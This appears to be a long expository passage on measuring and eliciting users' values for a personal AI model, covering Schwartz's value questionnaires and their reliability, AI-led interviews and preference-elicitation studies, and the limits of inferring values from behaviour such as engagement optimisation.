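1. Average the three answers for each value.
2. Average all 57 answers to get the person's own mean.
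3. Subtract the person's mean from each of the 19 scores.

The last step, centering, corrects for differences in how people use the scale. Some people call almost everyone "very much like me", while others rarely go above "moderately". Suppose Wendy and another user, Marcus, have the scores below. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses three of the original ten values, with six items each, as if they were the whole questionnaire.

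| | Security | Self-direction | Conformity | Own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wendy's scores | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Marcus's scores | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Wendy, centered | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | |
| Marcus, centered | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | |

Marcus's uncentered scores make him seem to care less about security than Wendy does about conformity, but their centered scores show identical priorities. An assistant usually needs to know a user's priorities, because most decisions involve giving up some of one thing to get more of another.

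But Marcus may really care less than Wendy about all three values, and centered scores can't show that. Each person's centered scores also always average zero, so one can't rise without others falling. This causes problems in some statistical analyses, and the scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centered scores and which should not.

A centered score still needs to be compared with other people's scores. Almost everywhere, people put caring for those close to them near the top and power near the bottom. Across the 49 groups, the median of the groups' average centered scores was +0.79 for caring, +0.28 for personal safety and −1.40 for power over people. Suppose Wendy scores +0.9 on both caring and personal safety. Both matter equally to her, but an assistant could have guessed her caring score without knowing anything about her, and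 only her safety score sets her apart from other people.

This also makes it easy to overrate a system that predicts values. A model that gave every user the average profile would get caring and power roughly right for most of them, so a designer should check whether the system's predictions are more accurate than the average profile.

### How far to trust one person's scores

Researchers mostly use these questionnaires to compare groups, where errors in individual answers tend to cancel out. An assistant works with one person's scores, so the errors matter much more.

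Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, and the rest is error. Suppose that users' scores on a value have a standard deviation of 0.8, which is a measure of how widely they spread, and that the reliability is 0.70. The standard error for one person is then

0.8 × √(1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.44.

If Wendy could take the questionnaire many times without remembering her answers, about 95% of her scores would fall within 0.86 points of their average. That 1.72-point range covers about a third of the 1-to-6 scale.

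Comparing two values is harder because both scores contain error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.44² + 0.44²), or about 0.62. So two scores must be about 1.2 points apart before the designer can be reasonably confident that one value matters more to the user. Centering doesn't help, since it subtracts the same number from both scores.

Suppose Wendy scores 5.33 on personal safety and 4.67 on tradition. If she had answered two of the six items one step differently, the scores would have been equal. Even if the two values mattered equally to her, error alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. Error is much less likely to explain why her score on excitement, 2.00, is 3.33 points below her score on personal safety.

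The numbers in this example are realistic. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, which tested the same people twice, found standard deviations between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the four broad groups of values. The two sets of scores correlated at between 0.71 and 0.78, lower than the average alpha of 0.84 for the broad groups in the 49-group study. The gap may partly reflect different samples or real changes in people's values between tests. But alpha also misses errors that affect a whole sitting, such as a bad mood, so the true error is probably somewhat larger than 0.44.

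A designer can reduce the standard error from 0.44 to about 0.31 by asking again a few weeks later and averaging the two sets of scores. The designer can also use only the four broad groups. With a standard deviation of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.84, the standard error falls to 0.28, but the assistant can then no longer distinguish Wendy's concern for safety from her respect for tradition.

It is safer to record which values are clearly high, which are clearly low and which are too close to rank. The profile shouldn't rank the values from 1 to 19, because most of the order in the middle would be noise. When a decision depends on two values that are close together, the assistant should ask the user.

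### Which form to use

Schwartz compares four questionnaires that measure the ten original values:

| Questionnaire | Items | Minutes for most people | Average alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-RR | 57 | 4–8 | 0.77 |
| PVQ40 | 40 | 4–8 | 0.64 |
| PVQ21 | 21 | 2–5 | 0.57 |
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 | 10–20 | 0.61 |

The PVQ-RR takes no longer than the 40-item form because each of its items is a single sentence, while the older forms often use two. The Schwartz Value Survey is the slowest because people have to read a whole list of abstract terms, such as "equality", to find the most and least important ones before rating them. It also works poorly online.

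The European Social Survey used an even shorter form, with 21 items, for its first eleven rounds. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the 20-item version that replaced it. Each item is now one sentence about "this person", so separate male and female versions are no longer needed. Achievement gets two items and each of the other 18 values gets one. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* offers 10-item and 20-item forms for researchers who have no space for more.

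With only one item, there is nothing to average, so the score is less precise. If three items give a standard error of 0.44, one gives about 0.76. Two values would then have to differ by about 2.1 points before the gap could be distinguished from measurement error, and since people can only answer in whole steps, Wendy would have to rate them three steps apart. That imprecision is acceptable in a survey that compares averages across thousands of people. For one person's assistant, saving about three minutes isn't worth the lost precision unless many users would otherwise give up halfway.

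### Rating or choosing

On the PVQ-RR, Wendy can say that every person described is very much like her. Best–worst scaling prevents this by asking her to pick the most and least important values from each of a series of short lists. Lee, Soutar and Louviere adapted the method to Schwartz's values in 2008.

If Wendy sees four values and picks the most and least important, she settles five of the six possible comparisons, and only the order of the middle two is unknown. With six values, the same two choices settle nine of 15 comparisons. The designer shows her a series of lists, arranged so that each value appears equally often and alongside different other values.

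The method forces trade-offs, so a user can't agree with everything, and flattering answers may be harder to give. But the scores show only relative priorities, so someone who cares intensely about all 19 values looks the same as someone who cares about none. Users must also choose between values that matter equally to them. If Wendy has to choose between caring for her family and being someone they can depend on, her answer may be nearly random. Covering 19 values also takes many lists. Liang and colleagues found best–worst choices more repeatable than ranking a full list, but that finding doesn't show how they compare with ratings.

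A reasonable compromise is to have the user rate all 57 items, then use a few best–worst lists to compare the values that scored near the top. Ratings are least able to separate those values from one another.

### Values in general, or for this task?

Schwartz's questionnaires mention no particular setting because they measure goals that apply across situations. But a person's priorities at work or with family can differ from their general ones, and Schwartz notes that researchers can measure priorities in a specific setting by changing the instructions. For example, Wendy's assistant could ask how much each woman the questionnaire describes is like her "when you are buying things for the household".

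Narrower questions are probably more useful for the task they mention, but less useful for others. Wendy may be cautious with her own money and generous when buying presents, and the assistant couldn't use her answers about shopping to decide how to handle her email. If the designer repeated all 57 items for each of three tasks, Wendy would have to answer 171. The published reliability figures may also no longer apply once the instructions change, so the designer has to test the new version.

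It makes sense for a general assistant to give the standard questionnaire once and add a few direct questions for each task. For ordering toner, for example, "Would you pay 10% more to buy from a local shop?" is more useful than another item about tradition, even though it isn't a measure of values.

### What can go wrong

Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The PVQ-RR has no reverse-worded items to detect it. Centering removes the effect if acquiescence raises all of a person's answers by the same amount, but not if the top of the scale limits how far some answers can rise. For example, someone who would have answered 6, 5 and 4 but adds a point wherever possible ends up with 6, 6 and 5, and the difference between the first two answers can't be recovered.

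Careless answers can be hard to spot. A user who clicks the same option 57 times gets a centered score of zero on every value, which looks like someone who holds all the values equally. Random clicking is worse because it would make the user seem to have strong convictions. The 19 scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.0, and the highest would typically be about 1.8 points above the user's mean.

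Two checks catch much of this. Most people take at least four minutes, or about four seconds per item, so a designer should be suspicious of anyone who finishes in under two minutes. The designer can also compare the three answers for each value. With random clicking, the highest and lowest answers differ by about 2.9 points on average. For an attentive person with the measurement error in the earlier example, the difference would be about 1.3 points if the three items are equally easy to agree with. If a user fails either check, the assistant should ask again later instead of storing the scores.

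People may also understand the same item differently. Schwartz and Cieciuch found that items related to their values in broadly the same way across the 49 groups, although self-enhancement needed some statistical adjustments. The data did not pass a stricter test, scalar invariance, which requires that people in different groups who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers. When data fail this test, a higher average in one country may come from the translation or from local habits of answering. So a company that wants to tell Wendy how she compares with other people should compare her with those who took the questionnaire in her language and country.

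People also differed in how finely they distinguished between values. The model that separates achievement, wealth and power over people fitted worse in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that where life is more precarious, these kinds of self-interest may be harder to tell apart, or the distinction may matter less.

Interviews can reveal problems that statistics miss. Sommer and colleagues describe testing the new short form with 21 people in Germany, some of them refugees. Most understood the items as intended, but Ukrainian refugees asked whether they should answer as the person they were before the war or the person they had become. They were also unsure which state was meant in an item about a strong state that can defend its citizens. The researchers added the word "now" to the instructions and told translators that "the state" is the one where the respondent lives.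 A user who has just had a child, lost a job or moved abroad could have the same difficulty, so the assistant should record when they answered and offer to repeat the questionnaire after a major change.

The last problem is that the list may omit some concerns. De Wet et al. (2022) examine Schwartz's claim that his ten values cover all the main types. Schwartz had tested the theory with almost 26,000 people in 44 countries. He concluded that there is no definitive answer to whether the ten are complete, although he could fit nearly every value on lists from different cultures into one of them.

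Even when a concern fits one of a questionnaire's categories, it can't always be recovered from the score. Wendy's wish to owe nobody anything could count as personal safety, and perhaps partly as the freedom to make her own decisions, so she would probably rate the items on both highly. But somebody who worries about burglars could give the same answers and would want quite different help from an assistant. The simplest fix is to show users their highest scores and ask what each one means to them.

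### From scores to behavior

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, tested how closely values relate to common behaviors that express them. They found that the answer depends on the value:

| Link with behavior | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation (excitement), tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism (pleasure), power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

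Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain much of the difference. Nearly everyone helps a relative in trouble, including people who don't consider it especially important, because others expect it. Helping is therefore only weakly related to a person's values. Nobody is under much pressure to go skydiving, so the people who do it are mostly those who like excitement.

Safety and family matter most to Wendy, but they belong to two of the values with the weakest links to behavior. Her low score on excitement may be more useful to her assistant, which can stop suggesting adventure holidays.

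More recent results for the 19 values are also mixed. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* found that 18 of the 19 values correlated with the behaviors meant to express them, but only 11 correlated more strongly with those behaviors than with the behaviors for any other value. Personal safety and caring, for example, each correlated most strongly with the behavior for a neighboring value. This fits the circle but makes it hard to say exactly what a high score predicts.

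The circle suggests that predictions would be better if they considered the whole pattern of values behind an action instead of one value at a time. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, a meta-analysis of helpful and harmful behavior, takes this approach. To predict whether Marcus will give to charity, for example, a designer should look at both how much he cares about other people and how much he cares about wealth, since giving would leave him with less money.

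Even so, *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2019) notes that the effects of values on behavior are generally not strong. If a value correlated with a behavior at 0.3, and a designer predicted that people in the top half on the value would also be in the top half on the behavior, and likewise for the bottom half, about 60% of the predictions would be right, compared with 50% for guessing.

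Single choices are harder to predict than general patterns because each one depends on many things besides the person's values. Wendy might order the expensive toner because the cheap one was out of stock. Over many purchases, such accidents tend to cancel out. Suppose a value correlates at only 0.15 with each purchase, and the purchases correlate with one another at 0.10. The value would then correlate at 0.34 with the total of ten purchases and at 0.44 with the total of fifty. A questionnaire can therefore be a fair guide to how someone shops over a year even if it predicts any single purchase poorly.

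A person's beliefs also affect how their values shape their choices. Ponizovskiy and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 1,724 people. Participants read short descriptions of choices. Some versions were neutral, while others presented the choice as serving or working against a particular value. Participants then said whether they thought the choice served the value, what they thought of the choice, and whether they would make it.

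How people's values related to their attitudes and intentions depended on their beliefs. People who held a value more strongly liked a choice more if they thought it served that value, and less if they thought it worked against it. The study measured what people intended to do, not what they did, but beliefs are likely to matter in practice too. Caring about nature will make someone want an electric car only if they believe it is better for the environment.

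The same applies when Wendy's assistant has to decide whether to add a three-year warranty to a new laptop. Her high score on personal safety seems to favor the warranty if she sees it as protection against a sudden bill, but she may instead see it as an overpriced product that shops push on nervous customers. Her questionnaire answers would be the same either way, so the assistant has to ask her what she thinks of warranties.

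## Interviewing users, in person or by AI

A question like the one about warranties works best in conversation, because the next question depends on the answer. If Wendy says warranties are a waste of money, the assistant can ask whether she has ever regretted not having one. If she says she always buys them, it can ask which ones she has used.

### How an interview works

Researchers who want this kind of detail often use a semi-structured interview, in which they plan the topics in advance but make up many of the questions as they go. The procedure has four steps:

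1. Write a guide. For each topic, it needs an opening question and a list of points to learn. On spending, the interviewer might ask Wendy about the last time she spent more than she had planned, and try to learn what she bought, what else she considered, who was involved and whether she would do it again.
2. Ask the opening question and let the user finish. Then ask about one missing or unclear point at a time. If an answer is general, ask for an example.
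3. Move to the next topic when the user has covered the listed points, or after a fixed number of questions. End the interview when the guide or the agreed time runs out.
4. Keep the full transcript, write a short summary, and ask the user to correct it.

*MimiTalk* (2025), which describes an AI interviewing system, recommends this format for AI interviewers because the guide gives the system enough direction but still lets it adjust its questions.

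People still write the interview guide, but an AI can conduct the interview. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system in which the participant speaks into a web browser and a speech model transcribes the answer. GPT-5.1 reads the guide and the conversation so far, then writes either a follow-up or a transition to the next topic, which a synthetic voice reads aloud. GPT-5.1 receives only the transcribed words, so it can't tell whether the participant laughed or sighed.

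Participants don't need an appointment for an AI interview. In the two studies in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), they used their own devices, answered by voice and chose their language. According to the paper, an AI interviewer may ask shallow follow-ups or leave relevant details out of its summaries. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, identify transcription errors and a limited ability to detect emotion as further problems.

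Follow-up questions have been hard to automate. In *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues, 2023), 399 employees of a large technology company discussed with a chatbot which values AI systems should respect. One version of the chatbot always asked people to elaborate and give an example, while two others used a GPT model to write follow-ups. The generated questions didn't lead people to write significantly more, and the answers rarely included personal motives or examples from people's own lives. Those models are several generations old, but it is still useful to know from the design work that the follow-ups became more relevant when the model first had to write down the person's opinion, their reason for it, and what they had left unexplained.

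Rogers and Carlsen (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a small AI model or a trained but non-expert human interviewer. In about the same time, the AI asked more than twice as many questions and collected about 65% more text, though only people in the AI group skipped questions. *AInterviewer* (2026), which reports a pilot of the same design and possibly the same data, attributes the extra text to how quickly the AI composes its questions. The human interviewers got slightly more specific answers (3.8 against 3.5), but that difference could be due to chance.

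### Letting the model choose the questions

A language model can choose the questions during an interview instead of following a fixed guide. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) calls this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The designer tells the model what to find out, such as which articles a person likes to read. At each turn, the model uses the whole conversation so far to write the question it predicts will reveal the most, and the user answers at whatever length they like. Afterwards, a model uses the transcript to estimate the probability that the user would say yes to a new case, such as an article they haven't seen.

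Li and colleagues tried three kinds of question. The model could invent a case for the user to judge ("Is it ethical to steal a loaf of bread if..."), ask a yes-or-no question, or ask an open question.

More questions should make the predictions better, but they also take up the user's time. Li and colleagues express this as a quantity to minimize:

α × (the user's effort) + β × (disagreement between the model's decisions and the user's own)

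The weights α and β set how much each matters. Suppose that without an interview, Wendy's assistant gets 30 of 100 decisions wrong. Five minutes of questions would cut that to 20, and ten minutes to 17. If a minute of her time counts as much as one wrong decision, the totals are 30, 25 and 27, so the assistant should stop after five minutes. If each wrong decision counts twice as much, the totals are 60, 45 and 44, and the longer interview is slightly better.

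The experiment gave each of its 388 participants up to five minutes and compared the predictions. It didn't search for the best stopping point. Of the participants, 241 answered questions from GPT-4, 86 wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and 61 labeled ready-made examples. The tasks were to predict which articles a person would want to read, when they thought it was ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text they would accept as email addresses. Only the article task included the labeled examples.

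The score was the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. Li and colleagues plot the gains instead of listing them, so the comparison here is a count of wins. Model-led questions had a modest advantage over user-written paragraphs, beating them in six of ten comparisons, or in seven when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did best, beating the paragraphs in all three tasks, although the bread task had too few participants to rule out chance. In the article task, the model's questions clearly beat labeled examples.

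People found answering the questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so. The paragraphs had gaps that their writers hadn't noticed. In the article task, people gave their paragraphs 5.3 out of 7 for covering what mattered, but only 3.9 after seeing the test articles. For email addresses, predictions based on the paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

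Other researchers have since tried to choose the questions more systematically. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes two successors. STaR-GATE teaches a model to ask clarifying questions, and PEBOL uses a statistical method to choose what to ask about next. A more basic objection is that users often can't answer even good questions.

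### Preferences that users don't volunteer

Wendy can say how much she wants to spend on a kettle. But she may not notice that she cares about the handle until she sees two kettles, and she can't say whether she wants a limescale filter until someone explains what it does. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that an assistant should ask about things like price, show examples for things like the handle, and explain things like the filter.

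They tested the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Any answer that wasn't blank counted as a preference, so these figures may overstate how much people learned from the help.

Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark of simulated shoppers, each based on a real person's past purchases or ratings. An AI assistant had five turns of conversation to help each shopper work out what they wanted, then searched a catalog and recommended five items. The best of the five models drew out 54% of a shopper's preferences for clothes, 40% for movies and 38% for books. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, shoppers ended up with the right item 94.3% of the time when the model received all their preferences at the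 start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them through conversation.

The benchmark is harsh because it counts every recorded feature of the target item as a preference, about 37 for clothes and 88 for a movie, and few people have that many preferences about a movie. Still, the transcripts contain mistakes that would also matter with real users. None of the models typically explained technical features, and GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things shoppers had already said clearly. When the researchers replaced the descriptions of the example items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini drew out 61% of preferences instead of 44%, and correct purchases rose from 36% to 46%.

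The order of the questions matters too. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) gave simulated users hidden preferences that they revealed only when asked. Four small models, all now old, succeeded between 32% and 98% of the time, depending on the task. In one example, a user who avoided spicy food wanted restaurant tips for Mumbai. GPT-4o mini asked about dietary needs in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked about Indian regions, local dishes and festivals before asking about diet in its fifth. An interviewer should therefore cover the broad topics before exploring any in detail.

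Newer models still miss many user preferences, even when they have much more information than a short chat provides. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can infer unstated preferences from records of people's daily lives, without asking them anything. The best of 54 models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 73.2% of the questions correctly when given the full record, a description of the person and a summary of insights from a survey.

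Users also change their preferences without saying so. In *HorizonBench* (2026), all 25 models tended to choose a preference the user had since abandoned, because the only sign of the change was an event in the user's life. If Wendy mentions that her brother has moved in, the assistant should ask again about anything the move could affect, such as the grocery budget.

### Putting a value into words

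Values raise the same problem as kettles, since a person may not know what a value requires until they see a case. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment to help people work this out. In their main example, characters pick apples on a grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner. The user decides whether one of the characters, colored blue, is behaving respectfully. The system works as follows:

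1. It sorts a large pool of recorded behavior into groups and shows the user a typical example from each. The user explains in a few sentences whether the behavior is respectful.
2. A language model guesses what the user is basing these judgments on and suggests other things to consider. The user says which of them matter, and can go back and judge the examples again.
3. The system looks for the example it is least sure about and asks the user to explain that one. It repeats this until its uncertainty falls below a set limit.
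4. A language model uses the whole conversation to judge new behavior on the user's behalf.

An earlier paper on the system, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), gives an example of the second step. The model guesses that the user cares whether the character stays in its own orchard, then asks whether it also matters if the character picks up garbage or steals apples.

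To choose the example for step 3, the system measures the model's uncertainty about each one by taking the difference between the probabilities it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful" and subtracting that from 1. An example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.90, while one with 0.99 and 0.01 has an uncertainty of 0.02, so the system would ask about the first.

Blair and colleagues ran two studies, allowing one round of reflection and one of uncertainty reduction. In one, 21 people defined respect in the orchards. In the other, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Each person then judged 50 new cases, and the researchers used 20 of these to test the predictions. For comparison, they made predictions without the reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on 30 of the same person's judgments.

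| | Respect (21 people) | Self-driving car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 judgments | 59% | 79% |
| Average time for the dialogue | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Approximate time for 30 judgments | 8 minutes | 7 minutes |

Guessing would score 50% in both studies. The dialogue helped, although part of the gain may have come from giving the model more text. So few people took part in the car study that the gain there could have been anywhere from 4 to 27 points. In that study, the networks predicted much better from seven minutes of yes-or-no judgments than the model did from 18 minutes of dialogue. Blair and colleagues used a GPT model that is now old, and a newer one might predict better from the same conversation.

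The dialogue did best on respect, where people disagreed most about what the value meant. Participants used 12 criteria in all, and only two people used the same set. One person considered only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven criteria each. A network trained on everyone's judgments together did no better than chance. Several participants changed their definition after reading the system's suggestions, which may have helped them think or steered their answers.

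Wendy could use the same method for "being careful with money". The assistant would show her a few invented purchases and ask which ones were careful. If she chose an expensive pair of boots but not a sofa bought on installments, the assistant might suggest that she minds debt more than high prices, and ask whether it also matters who the purchase is for.

### What follow-up questions add

Deng and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether adaptive questions are worth the extra effort. They asked 317 American homeowners about replacing windows and doors and about one brand. An AI interviewer talked to 139 of them, 154 recorded one spoken answer to each of a few fixed, open-ended questions, and 24 talked to professional interviewers. The researchers randomly assigned people to the AI or the fixed questions but recruited the 24 separately, so comparisons with human interviewers are less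 certain.

The fixed questions were quite detailed. One asked people to describe their whole purchase, including what triggered it, what research they did and who was involved. The AI interviewer's objective was to cover nearly the same list, but it could ask about whatever the person left out.

| | AI interviewer | Fixed questions | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 139 | 154 | 24 |
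| Words per participant | 952 | 609 | 1,404 |
| Different needs found in 24 interviews | About 112 | About 76 | 109 |
| Different needs found in all interviews | 238 | 188 | 109 |
| Cost per interview | $33 | $33 | $163 |
| Cost per need found | $19 | $27 | $36 |

A need here is a benefit the customer wants, such as lower energy bills. People who were asked follow-up questions mentioned an average of 7.3 of the nine themes about their purchase, compared with 5.9 for those given fixed questions and 6.1 for those interviewed by a human.

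The last row of the table understates the AI's advantage over human interviewers, because later interviews mostly reveal needs already found in earlier ones. Over 24 interviews, the AI would cost about $7 per need, compared with $36 for professional interviewers.

However, the researchers' software probably overcounted needs. It listed "cost-efficient window and door replacements" and "desire for a cost-effective solution for window replacement" as separate needs. People who talk longer will phrase the same wish in more ways, so some of the AI's lead over fixed questions may come from repetition.

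The one advantage human interviewers kept was that people sounded more positive, energetic and assertive with them than with the AI, according to software that rates emotion in speech. That could matter in an interview about Wendy's father and the care home, although some people disclose more to a machine.

An assistant needs to predict what one person will do, so Deng and colleagues also tested whether the richer interviews helped with that. They built a digital twin of each participant in the AI and fixed-question groups, meaning a language model that had the person's data and answered as that person would. The twins predicted how people would rate two advertising mailers and two commercials, and how they would rank two sets of three marketing claims. None of these had come up in the interviews. In the table below, the researchers' scores are converted into more familiar units:

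| What the twin knew | Average error on a 1–5 rating | Pairs of claims in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-question group, demographics only | 1.10 | 63% |
| Fixed-question group, with interview | 1.03 | 67% |
| AI group, demographics only | 1.08 | 66% |
| AI group, with interview | 1.03 | 67% |

The two kinds of interview led to almost identical predictions, which were not much better than predictions from age, income and other background facts. For the AI group, the improvements in this table could be due to chance. The twins with interviews also had people's answers to short questionnaires on topics such as price consciousness, so even these small gains may not all come from the interviews.

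Deng and colleagues identify two sources of error. The first is information missing from the interview. Someone's reaction to a mailer in a handwriting-style font may depend on things that never come up in a conversation about windows. The second is that the twin reasons differently from the person, even when it has the relevant information. People often reacted quickly to what they saw, while the twins gave more analytical explanations. On a scale from 0 (intuitive) to 4 (analytical), explanations of the mailer ratings averaged 1.3 for people and 2.2 for twins.

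The researchers measured both problems by having a language model compare people's explanations with their interviews and with the twins' explanations, on scales from 0 to 4. The twins' ratings were 2.9 percentage points more accurate for each extra point of relevant information in the interview, and 8.5 percentage points more accurate for each extra point of similarity in reasoning. The figure for reasoning is hard to interpret, because a twin that predicts the right rating will tend to write an explanation that resembles the person's.

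When the twin was also given the person's rating of the other mailer or commercial, along with their explanation, its average error fell from 1.03 to 0.85. That is more than three times the improvement the AI interview gave over demographics alone. The same approach didn't reliably improve the rankings of claims.

The study covers one kind of expensive purchase and six pieces of marketing, so follow-up questions may still improve predictions of other decisions. Researchers have also built twins from two-hour interviews, but Deng and colleagues point out that this work had no fixed-question group for comparison. For now, a designer who wants accurate predictions should spend part of the interview on cases that resemble the decisions the assistant will make. For example, the interviewer could ask Wendy how she feels about debt and also whether she would buy a particular laptop on a twelve-month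 payment plan.

### Time and cost

Most of the price difference between human and AI interviews in Deng and colleagues' study comes from the interviewer. A professional costs about $150 for half an hour, while the AI platform charged $20 per interview. Missed appointments raised the cost of the human interviews further. Neither price includes recruiting and paying participants, which a company interviewing its own users could often avoid. The fixed questions cost as much as the AI interview only because the researchers ran them on the same platform. A designer could put them in an ordinary web form for almost nothing.

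The user's time is harder to save. Sessions in all three groups lasted around 30 minutes, while the 57-item values questionnaire takes four to eight minutes. Cuevas and colleagues' chats took about 13 minutes, and Li and colleagues stopped theirs after five. An assistant can also spread its questions out and ask each one when a decision depends on it. Wendy might abandon a half-hour interview on her first evening but happily answer one question about warranties while she is buying the laptop.

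## Inferring values from what users do

An assistant can learn from Wendy's orders and emails without taking up any of her time. The reasoning behind this approach comes from economics.

### The revealed-preference argument

The economist Paul Samuelson argued that economists could work out people's preferences from what they buy. Applied to an assistant, the argument runs as follows:

1. People choose what they prefer from the options they have.
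2. The assistant can see what they chose and what else they could have chosen.
3. So the assistant can read their preferences off their choices.

Inferring values from behavior is appealing partly because choices involve giving something up. Wendy can write in a text box that she likes local shops without spending anything, but she has to pay more to buy from one.

However, people often don't choose what they prefer. Wendy may order from the same retailer out of habit, because it saved her card details years ago, so 50 orders may reflect one decision. She may also make a mistake, such as buying a cartridge that doesn't fit her printer. Or she may lack self-control and keep putting off a reply she means to send to the supplier. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that failing to reach a goal doesn't mean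 a person wanted to fail.

The assistant also rarely sees all the options a user had. The retailer's records show that Wendy bought toner, but not that the shop across town had run out of it. If she orders slippers for her father, the order looks like evidence of her own taste. Some people also behave differently once they know a system is learning from them.

Even with a perfect record of choices, the assistant would learn a user's preferences but not the values behind them. If Wendy buys the cheapest toner, she may dread debt, enjoy a bargain or not care about toner. People with these different motives would want different advice about a car loan, so the assistant needs some theory of why she chose it.

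Inferring values from behavior works best for deliberate, repeated choices between options the person knows. If Wendy compared three cartridges, then bought the same one six times and never returned it, the assistant can safely reorder it.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Users' lack of self-control is a particular problem for companies that learn from how long people stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

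Their model splits the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which cares whether the time is well spent. The user looks at one item after another, and four numbers determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
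- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user stays only as long as each item hooks them, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these wastes time worth W. This gives

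expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose Wendy watches cooking videos, with v = 1.3, W = 1 and q = 0.9. Her interest lasts ten videos on average, and she gains 0.3 from each.

| Chance that a video hooks her (p) | Videos per visit | Benefit per visit |
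|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.8 | None, because she stops visiting | 0 |

A company that tries different levels of p and keeps the one with the longest visits will settle on 0.75, where Wendy gets nothing out of watching. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that choosing p this way always leaves the user with no benefit when p is the only thing the company can change. If the company then makes the videos slightly harder to stop watching, Wendy quits, which someone who had seen only her rising viewing time would not expect.

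Better videos could have produced the same increase. If p had stayed at 0 and q had risen to about 0.923, Wendy would also have watched 13 videos, with a benefit of 3.9. The company can't tell from the length of her visits which of these happened.

Moreishness isn't always bad either. Suppose the more gripping videos are also more enjoyable, so that v = 1.3 + 0.4p. Wendy's benefit rises from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.87, where her visits are longest, at 16.5 videos. The company would see her viewing time increase throughout, so it wouldn't know to stop raising p at 0.5.

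The company in this model wants its users to be happy, so the harm comes from misreading their behavior rather than from greed. The model is theoretical and assumes that the reflective self can judge in advance whether a visit is worth it. Someone who misjudges this could keep coming back to visits that leave them worse off. Still, the model suggests that a decision to come back is better evidence of what a user values than a long visit, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. Developers who treat long conversations with an assistant as a sign of success run the same risk as the video company.

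### Why more data doesn't separate values from mistakes

With enough data, an assistant might seem able to work out for itself which of Wendy's choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behavior alone can't settle this. They describe a person with two unknowns. The reward function scores everything that could happen by how much the person wants it. The planner turns those wants into actions, and it includes all the person's biases and blunders. An observer sees only the result:

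planner(reward function) = behavior

For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. Wendy may have been silent for a week because she wants to answer the supplier but procrastinates, or because she wants to make him wait and is doing so effectively. Both explanations would fit even if the assistant knew what she would do in every possible situation.

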